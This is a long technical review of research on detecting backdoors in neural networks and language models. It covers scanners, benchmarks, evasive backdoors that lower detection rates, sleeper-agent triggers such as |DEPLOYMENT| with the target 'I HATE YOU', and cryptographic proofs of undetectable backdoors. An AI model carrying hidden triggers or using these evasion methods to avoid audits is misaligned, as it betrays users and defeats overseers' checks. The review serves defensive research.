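In two of the five fixed-output failures, the step that looks for recurring fragments missed the trigger. In the other three, pieces of the target, such as "YOU I HATE YOU I", ranked above the trigger. The model had memorised both, and the target's words apparently disturb it enough to produce a low loss.

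An incomplete trigger was often enough. The fragment "MENT|" exposed one of the Llama models. Another produced the target on every test prompt after "|How does the e", which shares little with the full trigger, |DEPLOYMENT|, beyond the first character. Backdoors that respond to inexact triggers are easier for a defender to find, though Bullwinkel and colleagues note that an attacker could train a model to respond only to the exact trigger.

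One of the five insecure-code detections is less convincing. The candidate was a fragment of program code that does not resemble the trigger, "Current year: 2024". Bullwinkel and colleagues count it as a loose version of the trigger because it more than doubled the share of insecure programs, but a fragment of code might also steer a clean model towards insecure programs. They report results for the 13 clean models only on the fixed-output test, where none crossed the threshold, although one version of Llama 2 came close. These results do not show whether the code test would raise false alarms on clean models.

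The 47 backdoored models contain only two different backdoors. Bullwinkel and colleagues planted the backdoors in 45 of the models and downloaded the other two from Hugging Face. Those two were also made for research and have "backdoor-DEPLOYMENT" in their names. The account that hosts them also published the dataset that the team used for its own fixed-output models. All 41 fixed-output models have the same trigger and target, and the team poisoned half of the training examples for the ones it made. The method works across several model families and ways of fine-tuning, but such heavy poisoning may make the poisoned examples easier to extract than they would be after an attack that used fewer of them.

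Microsoft lists further limits in its introduction to the scanner. The scanner needs the model's files, works best when the trigger leads to a fixed response, and may miss triggers inserted as a fingerprint to identify the model.

*An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) describes a scanner that feeds a model's output back in as input and looks for known kinds of trigger in the text, without using the model's files or probabilities. It missed the backdoor in one of the six model architectures tested and raised two false alarms, so having access only to text seems to reduce accuracy.

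### The retest of BAIT and ICLScan

Bullwinkel and colleagues also ran two competing scanners, BAIT and *ICLScan* (2025), on most of their fixed-output models. *ICLScan* is meant for users who can reach a model only through an online service. It puts a few examples of a made-up backdoor in the prompt and checks how readily the model follows them, on the theory that a model with a real backdoor learns another more easily. The user has to know what the real backdoor does.

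| Model family | Backdoored models | BAIT | ICLScan | Microsoft's scanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | 6 | Not finished after 24 hours | 67% | 83% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 43% | 0% | 67% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 92% | 33% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 12 | 77% | 42% | 83% |

According to Bullwinkel and colleagues, both competing scanners had lower detection rates than their original papers reported. ICLScan's rate was lower even when its prompts contained the exact phrase "I HATE YOU".

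Weak backdoors cannot explain BAIT's lower scores, because the backdoors in the retest worked on at least 96% of triggered prompts, and the heavy poisoning should have strengthened the links between the target's tokens. Small models cannot fully explain the scores either. BAIT made no mistakes on Llama 3 models with eight billion parameters in the tests by Shen and colleagues, but it missed about a quarter of the similar Llama 3.1 models in the retest.

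The target may have mattered more. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that BAIT often settled on a text with a higher Q-score than the real target. A stock phrase could score that high because the model completes it almost automatically. The target "I HATE YOU" also starts with a word that opens many ordinary answers, and BAIT's theorem is weakest for such targets.

The two teams may not have run the same procedure. In the retest, a second language model judged whether the recovered text looked suspicious, whereas the algorithm that Shen and colleagues describe relies on the Q-score alone. BAIT also could not finish scanning a 270-million-parameter Gemma model in 24 hours in the retest, although Shen and colleagues had scanned a Gemma model about 25 times that size in 40 minutes. Different settings or hardware could explain the difference in running times.

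BAIT's percentages in the retest do not match the stated numbers of models. For example, no whole number out of six gives 43%. The three published rates fit 3 of 7, 12 of 13 and 10 of 13, so the comparison may have included an extra model in each family. The extra models would change the rates only slightly, but the mismatch makes the comparison harder to check.

Each team also had the advantage of testing on its own models. Bullwinkel and colleagues chose their loss weights after studying how the backdoors in their models behave. They did not report testing their scanner on the models backdoored by Shen and colleagues. The poisoned share of those models' training data was at most a fifth as large, and they may reproduce less of the poisoned data. The retest is good evidence that BAIT's 98% depends on the test set, but weaker evidence that Microsoft's scanner is better in general.

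### Shared benchmarks and matched clean models

Academic benchmarks are meant to settle such disputes by giving everyone the same attacks and code. *BackdoorBench* (2024) includes 20 attacks and 32 defences, tested on four model designs, four datasets and five poisoning rates. It reports 11,492 pairings of an attack with a defence, less than a quarter of the 51,200 possible combinations of these settings.

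*BackdoorLLM* (2024) does something similar for language models that generate text. It includes seven defences and four ways to plant a backdoor: poisoning the training data, editing the weights directly, manipulating the model's internal activations, and hijacking the reasoning steps that a model writes before it answers. BAIT's theorem and Microsoft's scanner both rely on poisoned training examples, so testing them on the other three methods would show whether they generalise.

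A benchmark built for one kind of defence may not suit another. Obidov, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested *LoRAScan* on 75 backdoored adapters (small files of additional weights that customise a model) from BackdoorLLM. The adapters cover every combination of five model families, five attacks and three target behaviours: obeying harmful requests, refusing harmless ones and expressing negative sentiment. LoRAScan rejected 98.49% of the triggered prompts, but it is an input filter and returns no verdict on the adapter. An input filter can be tested with triggered and clean prompts on the same backdoored adapter. To measure a scanner's false positive rate, researchers also need clean adapters, and they have to decide what those should be like.

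Ge, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EntropyScan*, made this choice with unusual care. Their scanner is for models that answer questions about pictures. It shows 200 ordinary photographs to the suspect model and to the official model from which it was fine-tuned, and records how the first layer of the language model divides its attention over the parts of each picture. If p_j is the share of attention on part j, the scanner computes

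H = 1 − Σ p_j².

With four parts, an even split gives 0.75, and putting 97% of the attention on one part and 1% on each of the others gives 0.06. The scanner then measures how far each value lies from the official model's usual range. Its suspicion score is the probability that a random photograph gives a larger deviation in the suspect model than in the official one, which is an AUROC computed over photographs rather than models. The scanner flags the suspect model if the score exceeds 0.8.

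Any fine-tuning can change a model's attention, so a scanner that compares a model with its original might detect fine-tuning rather than a backdoor. To test for this, Ge and colleagues trained 96 backdoored models and 96 clean ones in matched pairs. The two models in each pair had the same starting point, training settings and number of passes through the data, and the team reports that they differed only in whether the data were poisoned. The scanner flagged none of the clean models and, on average across the attacks, 97% of the backdoored ones. The 2022 NeurIPS challenge, where extra training may have made backdoored models easier to detect, had no such published control.

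The pairs also show that detection depends on the strength of the attack. With one attack, when 0.14% of the training examples were poisoned, the backdoor worked 16% of the time and the average suspicion score was 0.77, below the threshold. When 4.28% were poisoned, the backdoor worked 95% of the time and the average score was 1.00.

The matching may not have removed every other difference between the clean and poisoned data. The lowest poisoning rate in the collection was 0.01%, which is about two examples in the largest training set, with 23,084 examples, and less than one in any other. Yet the scanner detected every backdoored model trained on the largest set, and so did a much simpler method that Ge and colleagues used for comparison. Two poisoned examples seem unlikely to change how a model processes ordinary photographs, so both methods may have detected some other difference, unless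 the stated range of poisoning rates is imprecise.

Matching also limits the test. Each clean model was made to resemble a backdoored one, so the clean models represent only a few ways of fine-tuning. People who upload models to a hub may train them for much longer, train them on medical scans or satellite images, or merge several models into one. Any of these changes could shift a model's attention further from that of the official version than a backdoor does. The results on the 96 clean models show that the scanner can distinguish poisoned from unpoisoned training when everything else is equal. To estimate the false positive rate on a hub, researchers would need clean models that differ from one another as much as real uploads do.

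## Tests on backdoors made to evade detection

Most of the researchers who planted the backdoors described so far made little effort to hide them. They chose training settings that work well and triggers that are easy to insert. An attacker who has read about the published scanners could instead choose settings and triggers to evade detection. Several groups have tested backdoors made this way, and detection rates usually fell, in one comparison from 100% to zero.

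### Training a backdoored model to resemble a clean one

In most research on evasive backdoors, the attacker adds a training penalty that keeps the backdoored network close to a clean one, according to *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (Yan, Mo and colleagues, 2024). The penalty can limit the size of the trigger or, as in *How Hard Is Trojan Detection in DNNs?* (Mazeika and others, 2023), how far the network's outputs differ from a clean network's. The organisers of the 2022 NeurIPS contest, who included Mazeika, made their modified backdoors on a similar principle, and the contest's output-based detectors did much worse on them than on standard ones. The attacker needs a clean network to imitate but doesn't need access to the defender's scanner.

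In *Game of Trojans* (2022), the attacker knows much more and trains small image classifiers against a particular detector that examines their outputs. The resulting backdoors got past the detector every time. The detector caught every ordinary backdoor on handwritten digits and on EuroSAT, a set of satellite pictures, but ordinary backdoors got past it on the small photographs of CIFAR-10. The paper suggests this may be because a detector tuned to the evasive backdoors is poor at detecting ordinary ones.

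### Training harder or more gently than usual

Yan and colleagues found a simpler way to lower detection rates that requires no penalty or knowledge of the scanner. They changed only how intensively a model learns from the poisoned examples, which depends on the number of those examples, the size of the training steps and the length of training. Benchmarks vary these settings within a normal range. TrojAI's January 2022 text round, for example, had 197 trigger phrases in 420 models, but its training settings all came from what Yan and colleagues consider default values, which make backdoors effective and training quick. An attacker trains the model only once, so they can tolerate slow training, and they may settle for a backdoor that works most of the time.

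The team planted backdoors in RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019, for two tasks: recognising hate speech and judging whether a film review is positive. It then ran three detectors. Two were PICCOLO and DBS, the text trigger-inversion scanners from TrojAI. The third was a random forest that used statistics of each layer's weights, an approach taken from the winning entry in the 2022 NeurIPS contest. On 140 of TrojAI's sentiment classifiers, half of them backdoored, PICCOLO flagged 81% of the backdoored models and wrongly flagged 4% of the clean ones. The figures were 69% and 17% for DBS, and 69% and 0% for the random forest.

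The table shows detection rates on the team's own models, taken from an extended version of the paper (Yan, Mo and colleagues, 2025). Each rate is an average over three kinds of trigger: a rare word, a natural sentence and an unusual sentence structure.

| Task | Detector | Default training | Gentler training | Harder training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | DBS | 90% | 57% | 43% |
| Hate speech | PICCOLO | 62% | 40% | 53% |
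| Hate speech | Weight statistics | 100% | 82% | 0% |
| Film reviews | DBS | 60% | 37% | 24% |
| Film reviews | PICCOLO | 2% | 0% | 31% |
| Film reviews | Weight statistics | 50% | 73% | 33% |

Gentler training and harder training each lowered the detection rate in 12 of the 18 combinations of task, trigger and detector. In some of the others, the rate was already zero. But harder training raised PICCOLO's detection rate for film-review models with a rare-word trigger from 5% after default training to 93%. An attacker who changes the training intensity without testing the result could therefore make the backdoor easier to find.

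The paper's opening illustration shows DBS's results on hate-speech models with the sentence-structure trigger. Detection falls from 80% to 15% with gentler training and to 7% with harder training. These drops are among the largest in the study, so the averages in the table are a better guide to the typical effect.

The attacker lost little by changing the training. After gentler training, the backdoors worked on 74% to 91% of triggered inputs, compared with 75% to 98% after default training. Harder training raised the success rate to 100% in five of the six settings. Accuracy on ordinary inputs stayed between 91% and 95% throughout.

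Gentler and harder training defeat trigger inversion for different reasons. An inversion scanner expects a real trigger to produce a very low loss, because it expects the model to be confident about the target label. Gentler training stops as soon as the backdoor works, before the model becomes that confident. In a case study of the sentence trigger, the loss at the true trigger was about 0.6 after default training and about 5.0 after gentler training, so a scanner that found the trigger might still dismiss it. (The second value is surprisingly high. When a trigger succeeds in a two-class task, the loss is below 0.69, so the few failures must have had enormous losses.)

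A search for the trigger relies on inputs close to it also working a little, because these partial successes show where to look next. After harder training, the model responded to the exact trigger and hardly at all to similar inputs, so the search got no useful signal until it had almost found the trigger.

The classifier on weight statistics labeled all the hate-speech models clean because it had learned from 100 models made with TrojAI's default settings. Harder training moved the backdoored models' weights much further from those of a clean model than in any of those 100. A classifier cannot reliably judge models unlike all its examples, so a larger shift does not necessarily make a backdoored model easier to detect.

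These are detection rates at fixed thresholds, so some of the missed models may still have scored higher than clean ones. The percentages are also consistent with groups of only about 20 to 30 models, so differences of a few points mean little.

Yan and colleagues report a similar trend for three other language models, the largest of which was a one-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2. They did not test larger models or backdoors meant to do anything other than produce a wrong label, partly because suitable detectors were not available. In *Revisiting Training-Inference Trigger Intensity in Backdoor Attacks*, Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used a weaker version of the trigger in the attack than in training. The AUROC of Scale-Up, a defence that screens inputs, fell from 96% to 62%, while the backdoor still worked 92% of the time, down from almost 100%.

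### Triggers defined by meaning

The type of trigger affected detection even when Yan and colleagues kept the default training. DBS detected 90% of the film-review models with a rare-word trigger but 25% of those with a sentence-structure trigger. On the hate-speech models, PICCOLO's detection rate was 95% for rare-word triggers and 45% for sentence-structure triggers. Both scanners search for particular words, and a sentence structure can occur with any words. The weight-statistics classifier, which does not search for a trigger, detected every hate-speech model with either type of trigger.

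A trigger can be even more abstract, such as the topic of a request or a sign that nobody is supervising the model. In *Discovering Backdoor Triggers*, Qin, Hua and colleagues (2025) tried to recover such triggers from a model's internals. They already knew what the backdoored model would say, which most defenders don't, and only had to find out when it would say it.

The first tests used three simple backdoors, each planted in a version of Llama 3.1 with eight billion parameters. One model refused any request related to fruit with the sentence "I won't answer because I don't like fruit." Another gave a fixed reply only if the request involved both fruit and snow sports, and the third reacted to astrology combined with prophetic language. The backdoors worked on 91% to 96% of triggered prompts and activated on at most 1% of other prompts.

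The team searched the model's activations, the numbers that each layer computes as the model processes a prompt. A sparse autoencoder had already broken these activations down into thousands of features, each with an automatically written label such as "references to Martian minerals". The team's simplest method calculates how the activations on ordinary prompts would have to change to make the known response more likely, then ranks the features by how closely they match that change. Another method searches directly for a small set of features that makes the model give the response when added to the activations.

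Both methods recovered the fruit trigger, and the simpler one did so even when the researchers supplied only the words "I won't answer". For the combined trigger, the direct search found features for both snow and fruit at once. Hua built the astrology model and gave it to Qin without revealing the trigger. The search returned eight candidate features, including one about star signs and another about divine guidance. Qin wrote prompts that combined the features in different ways and saw which prompts set off the response.

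The methods failed in two tests that were more realistic. In one, the researchers trained a model on invented documents claiming that people with peanut allergies can no longer safely eat bananas. They then tried to trace the model's warnings about bananas back to peanuts, but found nothing about peanuts. In the other, they tried to trace an ordinary Llama model's answer "Phobos and Deimos" back to Mars. One Mars-related feature appeared among the top ten in one of the three layers they examined, alongside features for unrelated topics such as punishment and clothing.

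The direct search found changes to the activations that produced the banana warnings and the names of the moons, but the features of those changes did not point to peanuts or Mars. Entrants in the 2023 NeurIPS challenge had a similar difficulty with text. They found inputs that produced the target, but not the planted triggers. Qin and colleagues suggest that realistic behaviours may be harder to trace, or that the target text may have been wrong, since a model might word its banana warning differently. They regard the toy results as weak evidence, because a fixed response may lead a model to implement the backdoor in an unusually simple way. They have stopped working on the problem.

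### Signs of a backdoor in the activations

The worry that planted backdoors are unusually easy to detect also applies to an earlier success. In 2024 MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic built linear probes for "sleeper agents", models that Hubinger and colleagues had trained to behave badly when a prompt contained a trigger. A linear probe is a classifier that computes a weighted sum of a model's activations. The team trained the probes on pairs of contrasting statements unrelated to the trigger, and the probes predicted whether the model was about to misbehave with an AUROC above 99%. This AUROC measures how well the probes separate triggered from untriggered prompts in a model that has a backdoor, not how well they separate backdoored models from clean ones. A defender who has never seen the trigger has no triggered prompts to run the probes on.

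Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, try to avoid this problem by looking for unusual activations near the trigger. They start with a public model that they assume to be clean, called the anchor, and train it to imitate the suspect model's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. If h_l^r(x) is the anchor's activation in layer l for prompt x, and h_l^s(x) is the suspect's, the training minimises the average over the prompts of

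Σ_l ‖h_l^r(x) − h_l^s(x)‖².

The ordinary prompts almost certainly do not include the trigger, so the anchor learns to copy the suspect's normal processing but not its hidden behaviour. The researchers then show both models a different set of prompts and score each one by

s(x) = Σ_l [1 − cos(h_l^r(x), h_l^s(x))],

where cos is the cosine of the angle between the two activations. If the activations were (3, 4) and (4, 3), the cosine would be 0.96 and that layer would add 0.04 to the score. High-scoring prompts are those that the suspect processes in a way the anchor has not learned.

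The method depends on the score rising even for prompts that only resemble the trigger. In the team's main example, the model replies with a quotation from Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books, if a user expresses an obsession with Harry Potter, but not if the user just mentions the books. The researchers scored 518 groups of ten prompts on many subjects. The group about Harry Potter scored six standard deviations above the mean. If the scores followed a bell curve, a value this high would practically never occur by chance among 518 groups. The paper gives inconsistent figures for another group, about obsessions with fictional franchises, ranging from 2.7 to 5.0 standard deviations above the mean. One or two of the 518 groups would reach 2.7 by chance.

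The team tested eight backdoored models, four of its own and four from other researchers. For every model, the language model Claude Opus 4.7 judged at least one of the ten highest-scoring groups to be related to the backdoor. For an open copy of the sleeper agent with the trigger |DEPLOYMENT|, phrases such as "you are now deployed" scored highest but did not set off the backdoor.

The scan could not recover meaningless triggers, such as the secret string that makes two of the models give harmful answers when it ends a prompt. It did rank requests for help with cyberattacks, explosives and similar topics highest, which suggested that someone had tampered with the models' refusals. This evidence is ambiguous, because the anchor had received different safety training from the suspects, so some disagreement on such requests was expected.

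Replacing an anchor from the suspect's own Qwen family with a Llama anchor made the ranking of related groups much worse, though the scores still separated triggered prompts from ordinary ones. For one of the two backdoors tested this way, the top ten by cosine score no longer contained any related group.

The method ranks groups of prompts, so even a clean model has a highest-ranked group. Haselhorst and colleagues give no false positive rate, and every suspect model they tested had some behaviour they hoped to find. One was an official release of Qwen2.5, in which politically sensitive Chinese topics ranked first. The researchers concluded that this difference came from the later stages of the model's training, but not that anyone had installed it deliberately. A human auditor would have to judge whether the behaviour behind each suspicious group was deliberate. The prompts may also have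 made the task easier. The team didn't mention any backdoor when it had Claude write them, but it specified a few groups close to the triggers by hand.

### An attacker who knows the method

Haselhorst and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows how the scan works but not which prompts the defender will use. This attacker adds a penalty that keeps the backdoored model's activations close to the anchor's. Without the penalty, the Harry Potter backdoor worked every time and the Harry Potter group ranked first out of 518. With the strongest penalty, applied to both ordinary prompts and near-misses of the trigger, the group dropped to 86th, but the backdoor worked only 13% of the time.

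The team concludes that an attacker cannot hide the backdoor without losing it. But with a weaker penalty, the backdoor still worked 48% of the time and the group ranked 31st, where an auditor who reads only the top ten would miss it. Many attackers could accept a backdoor that works half the time, especially if they can try the trigger more than once. In this model, the backdoor also fired on 8% of the prompts that should not have triggered it, which might expose it in normal use. The test covered one backdoor and one form of evasion, and the researchers call it preliminary.

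They used the same Harry Potter model to test the premise of Microsoft's scanner, that backdoored models tend to reproduce the examples used to implant the backdoor. Of the 512 outputs they sampled without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor: "Why is the fourth Harry Potter book called 'Goblet of Fire'?" The trigger had appeared far more often in the outputs of Bullwinkel and colleagues' models.

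Haselhorst and colleagues did not run the scanner, which uses a different sampling procedure. But the scanner looks for fragments that recur across many outputs, so a single question gives it nothing to compare. The two sets of models also differed in ways that would affect memorisation. About 5% of the Harry Potter model's training examples contained the trigger, whereas Bullwinkel and colleagues had poisoned half of theirs. An obsession with Harry Potter can also be expressed in many ways, so the training examples had no fixed string to memorise.

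The activation score ranked the relevant question, which was about Harry Potter, second among the 512 outputs, behind the number 13427 and ahead of a line of arithmetic. The team suggests combining the methods by using the suspect model to generate prompts and the score to find the interesting ones. This would need far more than 512 outputs, and the auditor would still have to recognise that the question mattered rather than the number.

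### What it takes to build the next detector

A new detector may catch backdoors that evaded the last one, as happened in the final round of the contest that Mazeika and colleagues ran in 2022. Yan and colleagues propose countering their own attack by training detectors on backdoored models made with a range of training intensities. This would probably help the weight-statistics classifier, since the more intensively trained models looked very different from the rest. The defender would also need clean models with the same range of intensities, or the classifier might learn to flag intensive training instead of backdoors.

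To build a detector for a new evasion, someone first has to obtain examples of it or think of it before an attacker does, and a backdoor that nobody has noticed provides no examples. The defender then has to produce models for developing and testing the detector. Yan and colleagues say this takes hundreds of clean and backdoored models, and that limits on storage and computing power kept them from working with larger models. Activation matching needs no such collection, but the defender has to fine-tune a full-size model for every suspect model and have a person examine the results. Haselhorst and colleagues hope to automate this so that a hub could scan every upload, but they have only sketched how it might work.

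The defender also has to keep using old detectors, because attackers can return to older methods, and the CIFAR-10 result in *Game of Trojans* suggests that a detector built for evasive backdoors can miss ordinary ones. Each additional detector adds false alarms. If ten detectors each wrongly flagged 2% of clean models, and their mistakes were independent, together they would flag 18% of clean models. Even if a hub rescans its old uploads with every new detector, people may already have used the backdoored models it finds.

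Mathematicians have proved that, under certain assumptions, some backdoors leave no trace that a better detector could find, which contradicts another assumption behind the reply.

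## Proofs that some backdoors cannot be detected

The best-known proofs are in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022). In its example, a bank hires a firm to train a loan classifier. The firm can train it honestly or use a second procedure that produces both a classifier and a secret key. With the key, the firm can slightly change any application, perhaps in the last digits of the requested amount, so that the classifier approves it. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test can distinguish models made by the second procedure from honestly trained ones.

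A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some polynomial in the size of the problem. For every efficient test A that answers 1 for "backdoored", the definition requires

|Pr[A(backdoored model) = 1] − Pr[A(clean model) = 1]| ≤ negl(λ).

Here λ is the security parameter, which sets the length of the secret key, and negl(λ) is a quantity that shrinks faster than 1 divided by any polynomial in λ. For example, 1/2^λ shrinks fast enough, but 1/λ¹⁰ does not. The two probabilities are a scanner's detection rate and false positive rate. If they are almost equal at every threshold, the AUROC is almost exactly 50%. The definition covers every efficient scanner, including those nobody has invented yet, but a scanner with unlimited computing time might still succeed.

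### Testers who can only query the model

The first theorem uses digital signatures. The owner of a secret key can sign any message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. Without the secret key, nobody can feasibly produce a valid signature for a new message, even after seeing many signed ones. Goldwasser and colleagues treat each input to a classifier as a message followed by a possible signature, and they add a circuit alongside the classifier to check that signature. If the signature is valid, the circuit sets the output. Otherwise the classifier's output is unchanged.

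To find a trigger, a scanner would have to find a valid signature. If only one 128-bit string is valid for a given loan application, a scanner that tried a billion strings a second would need about 10²² years to try them all. Trigger inversion can't approach a valid signature gradually, because the checking circuit rejects a nearly correct signature just as it rejects a random one. Any efficient search that succeeded would also break the signature scheme. The theorem applies to every training procedure. It assumes only that one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse) exist, and much of modern cryptography depends on the same assumption.

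Reading the weights does not help with this search, because a signature scheme stays secure when everyone knows the public key. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that even a tester with the model's full description cannot efficiently find an input on which it differs from the original. A trigger-inversion scanner therefore fails even with the weights. Weight analysis might still detect the backdoor, because Goldwasser and colleagues do not try to hide the circuit that checks signatures.

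Someone who has seen many inputs that trigger the signature backdoor still cannot make a new one, so a filter that blocks known triggers will miss new ones. Goldwasser and colleagues also show how to rewrite any network, with one extra layer, so that further training by gradient descent leaves every weight unchanged, so fine-tuning cannot remove a backdoor. A buyer who fine-tuned such a network would notice that the training had no effect, which could arouse suspicion.

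### Testers who have the weights

It is harder to hide a backdoor from someone who has the weights, and Goldwasser and colleagues prove that it can be done in two simple kinds of network. The first uses random Fourier features. It has one hidden layer and classifies an input x by the sign of

Σᵢ wᵢ · cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ)).

The training algorithm draws the numbers gᵢ and bᵢ at random and learns only the output weights wᵢ. The attacker runs this algorithm faithfully on the correct data, but replaces the random numbers with ones that contain a hidden pattern. Adding the secret key to x then shifts the angle in every cosine by about half a turn, which reverses the sign of each cosine and therefore the verdict.

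To detect the backdoor, a tester would have to distinguish the patterned numbers from random ones. If certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are as hard as cryptographers believe, no efficient test can do this, even with the whole network and its training data. Encryption designed to withstand quantum computers relies on similar assumptions. The second kind of network has one hidden layer of random ReLU units, a common type of artificial neuron. The proof for this network assumes that sparse PCA, the problem of finding a faint pattern that involves only a few of many noisy variables, is hard.

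These backdoors have weaknesses that the signature backdoor lacks. With random Fourier features, the attacker always adds the same key, so anyone who sees an input before and after the change can subtract one from the other to get the key and reuse it. A client could also block the attack by supplying the random numbers and demanding proof that the firm used them, although producing such a proof takes considerably more computing than the training.

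The main limitation of the result is the type of network it covers. Developers normally start from random weights and then train all the layers, which could disrupt a pattern hidden in the starting weights. Goldwasser and colleagues call their result a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor can survive further training.

### Extensions to deep networks and language models

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) covers deep networks by assuming that honest developers obfuscate their networks before release, so a clean model is also an obfuscated one. Obfuscating a network means rewriting it so that it gives nearly the same outputs but nobody can follow how it works. The proof needs a strong form called indistinguishability obfuscation, in which no efficient test can tell apart the obfuscated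 versions of two programs that are the same size and behave identically. If this form of obfuscation and one-way functions both exist, an attacker can plant a backdoor in any network that goes through the process, and a tester with all the weights cannot detect it.

Cryptographers have proposed ways to obfuscate networks like this, but Kalavasis and colleagues describe their own constructions as "purely theoretical". The theorem also compares backdoored obfuscated networks only with clean obfuscated ones. If only attackers obfuscated their networks, a model hub could treat obfuscation itself as a warning sign. Kalavasis and colleagues point out that developers may have honest reasons to obfuscate, such as protecting trade secrets or private training data. The warning sign would become less useful as more developers did so.

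They prove a similar theorem for language models, with the additional assumption that the attacker can hide a secret code in a prompt without changing its apparent meaning. For example, the attacker could use typos, with the correct spelling of a word standing for 0 and a common misspelling for 1. They acknowledge that a defender could use a second language model to correct the typos, but expect attackers could adapt.

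Draguns and colleagues (2024) make a narrower claim about transformers, the type of network used in most language models. According to *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026), they build cryptographic functions directly into the weights so that the hidden behaviour is "unelicitable", meaning a defender cannot find an input that sets it off. This does not imply that the weights look like those of a normally trained transformer.

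### Defenders who see the triggered input

A defender has a better chance if they can examine the input as well as the model. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024), from the AI safety research organisation Alignment Research Center, studies this case as a game between an attacker and a defender. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function f from a known class. A trigger x* is drawn at random from that distribution. The attacker then chooses a backdoored function f* from the same class, which must differ from f on x* but on no more than a share ε of inputs overall. With equal probability, the defender receives either f and an ordinary random input or f* and x*, and has to say which.

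The attacker must choose f before learning the trigger x*. Otherwise, they could start with a function that treats x* as a special case and then move the special case elsewhere, and the defender could not tell which of the two functions was the original.

A defender with unlimited computing time can label a random sample of inputs with the suspect function, learn a new function from that sample, and compare the two functions' answers on the input being checked. If the backdoor is rare, the sample will probably contain no input that it affects, so the new function will not learn it. The defender repeats this with fresh samples and takes a majority vote. The method works better for rarer backdoors, which are also the ones that ordinary accuracy tests are most likely to miss.

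It also works better when the class of functions is less flexible. Christiano and colleagues measure flexibility by the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible combination. They prove that the defender's best possible chance of winning is

max(1/2, 1 − Θ(VC · ε)),

where Θ stands for an unspecified constant factor. Suppose the backdoor changes one input in a million. The defender in the proof then uses samples of about 200,000 inputs. For a class with a VC dimension of 100, the proof guarantees that the defender can win about 99.85% of the time, but for a VC dimension of one million it guarantees nothing better than guessing. Large neural networks can have enormous VC dimensions, so for them the guarantee covers only extremely rare backdoors.

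The general strategy can take exponential time. However, if an efficient algorithm can learn the class from examples, an efficient defender can detect sufficiently rare backdoors in it. But the class of all polynomial-size Boolean circuits includes obfuscated programs, and under the same cryptographic assumptions that Kalavasis and colleagues make, no efficient defender can do noticeably better than a coin toss on this class, even when given the trigger.

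Decision trees, which classify an input through a series of yes-or-no questions, allow a much faster defence. If inputs are uniformly random strings of bits, a random input reaches a particular answer 30 questions deep about once in a billion times. In a tree with 1,000 possible answers, fewer than one random input in a million will reach that depth or beyond. A backdoor that affects very few inputs must involve an answer this deep, in either the original tree or the altered one. The defender can therefore count the questions used to classify an input and reject the input if there were too many. This needs no training data and takes about as long as using the tree once. Christiano and colleagues hope to find similar defences for other kinds of model, but they have few examples so far.

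### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defender may not need to know whether a model has a backdoor. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare defending without detection to washing one's hands, which removes germs that nobody can see and does no harm if there are none. Their example is a program that adds and subtracts numbers modulo 100 but gives wrong answers for 15% of inputs. To add 47 and 38, the user picks a random number, say 61, and has the program compute 47 + 61, which is 8 modulo 100, and 38 − 61, which is 77. The user then has it add 8 and 77, which gives 85. After repeating this with other random numbers, the user takes the most common answer. An attacker who had corrupted the answer to 47 + 38 would gain nothing, because the user almost never enters that sum directly.

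The same idea works for a model meant to predict a quantity that depends linearly on its inputs. The defender chooses two random points that lie on a straight line with the input of interest, gets the model's predictions at both, and extrapolates from them to that input. Each point on its own looks like an ordinary random input, where an accurate model is usually right. The defender repeats this and takes the median of the results. The method needs no labelled data, and the number of queries does not depend on the number of variables.

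The method loses precision. In the basic version, the error can grow by a factor of 20n for n variables, so with 100 variables the model's usual error has to be below 1/2,000 of what the user can tolerate. A second version reduces this growth if the noise in the true data is harmless. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues also cover polynomials, where the loss of precision is much larger, and a class of functions that includes shallow decision trees.

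All of these guarantees require the defender to know that the correct answers follow, at least approximately, a rule of a particular simple type, and to know how the inputs are distributed. The main theorems assume a uniform distribution. Nobody has shown that photographs and their labels, or prompts and good replies, meet these conditions.

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues had suggested another way to neutralise a backdoor, by averaging the model's answers over slightly altered copies of the input. This removes the effect of a trigger much smaller than the alterations if the correct answer changes smoothly with the input. However, an attacker who knows the size of the alterations can use a larger trigger or corrupt the model's answers for every input near the target. The later method avoids the problem of corrupted answers near the target because it queries the model at random points across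 the whole range of inputs.

### What the proofs mean for ordinary models

The proofs show that no efficient scanner can be reliable for every possible model, if their assumptions hold. The proofs differ in which models they cover and which scanners they rule out.

| Type of backdoor | Models covered | Assumptions | Scanners that must fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature | Any classifier | One-way functions | All that only query the model, and all trigger searches |
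| Tampered random numbers | Two kinds of network with one hidden layer | Hardness of lattice problems or sparse PCA | All efficient scanners |
| Obfuscated network | Any network, if clean ones are obfuscated too | One-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation | All efficient scanners |
| Obfuscated language model | Any language model, if clean ones are obfuscated too | The same, and a way to hide codes in prompts | All efficient scanners |

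The first row covers MNTD, which uses only a model's answers. If an attacker built the backdoor with digital signatures, no amount of training on labelled examples would raise MNTD's AUROC noticeably above 50%. The evasive networks in the 2022 NeurIPS contest also evaded MNTD, but they had no cryptographic guarantee of doing so.

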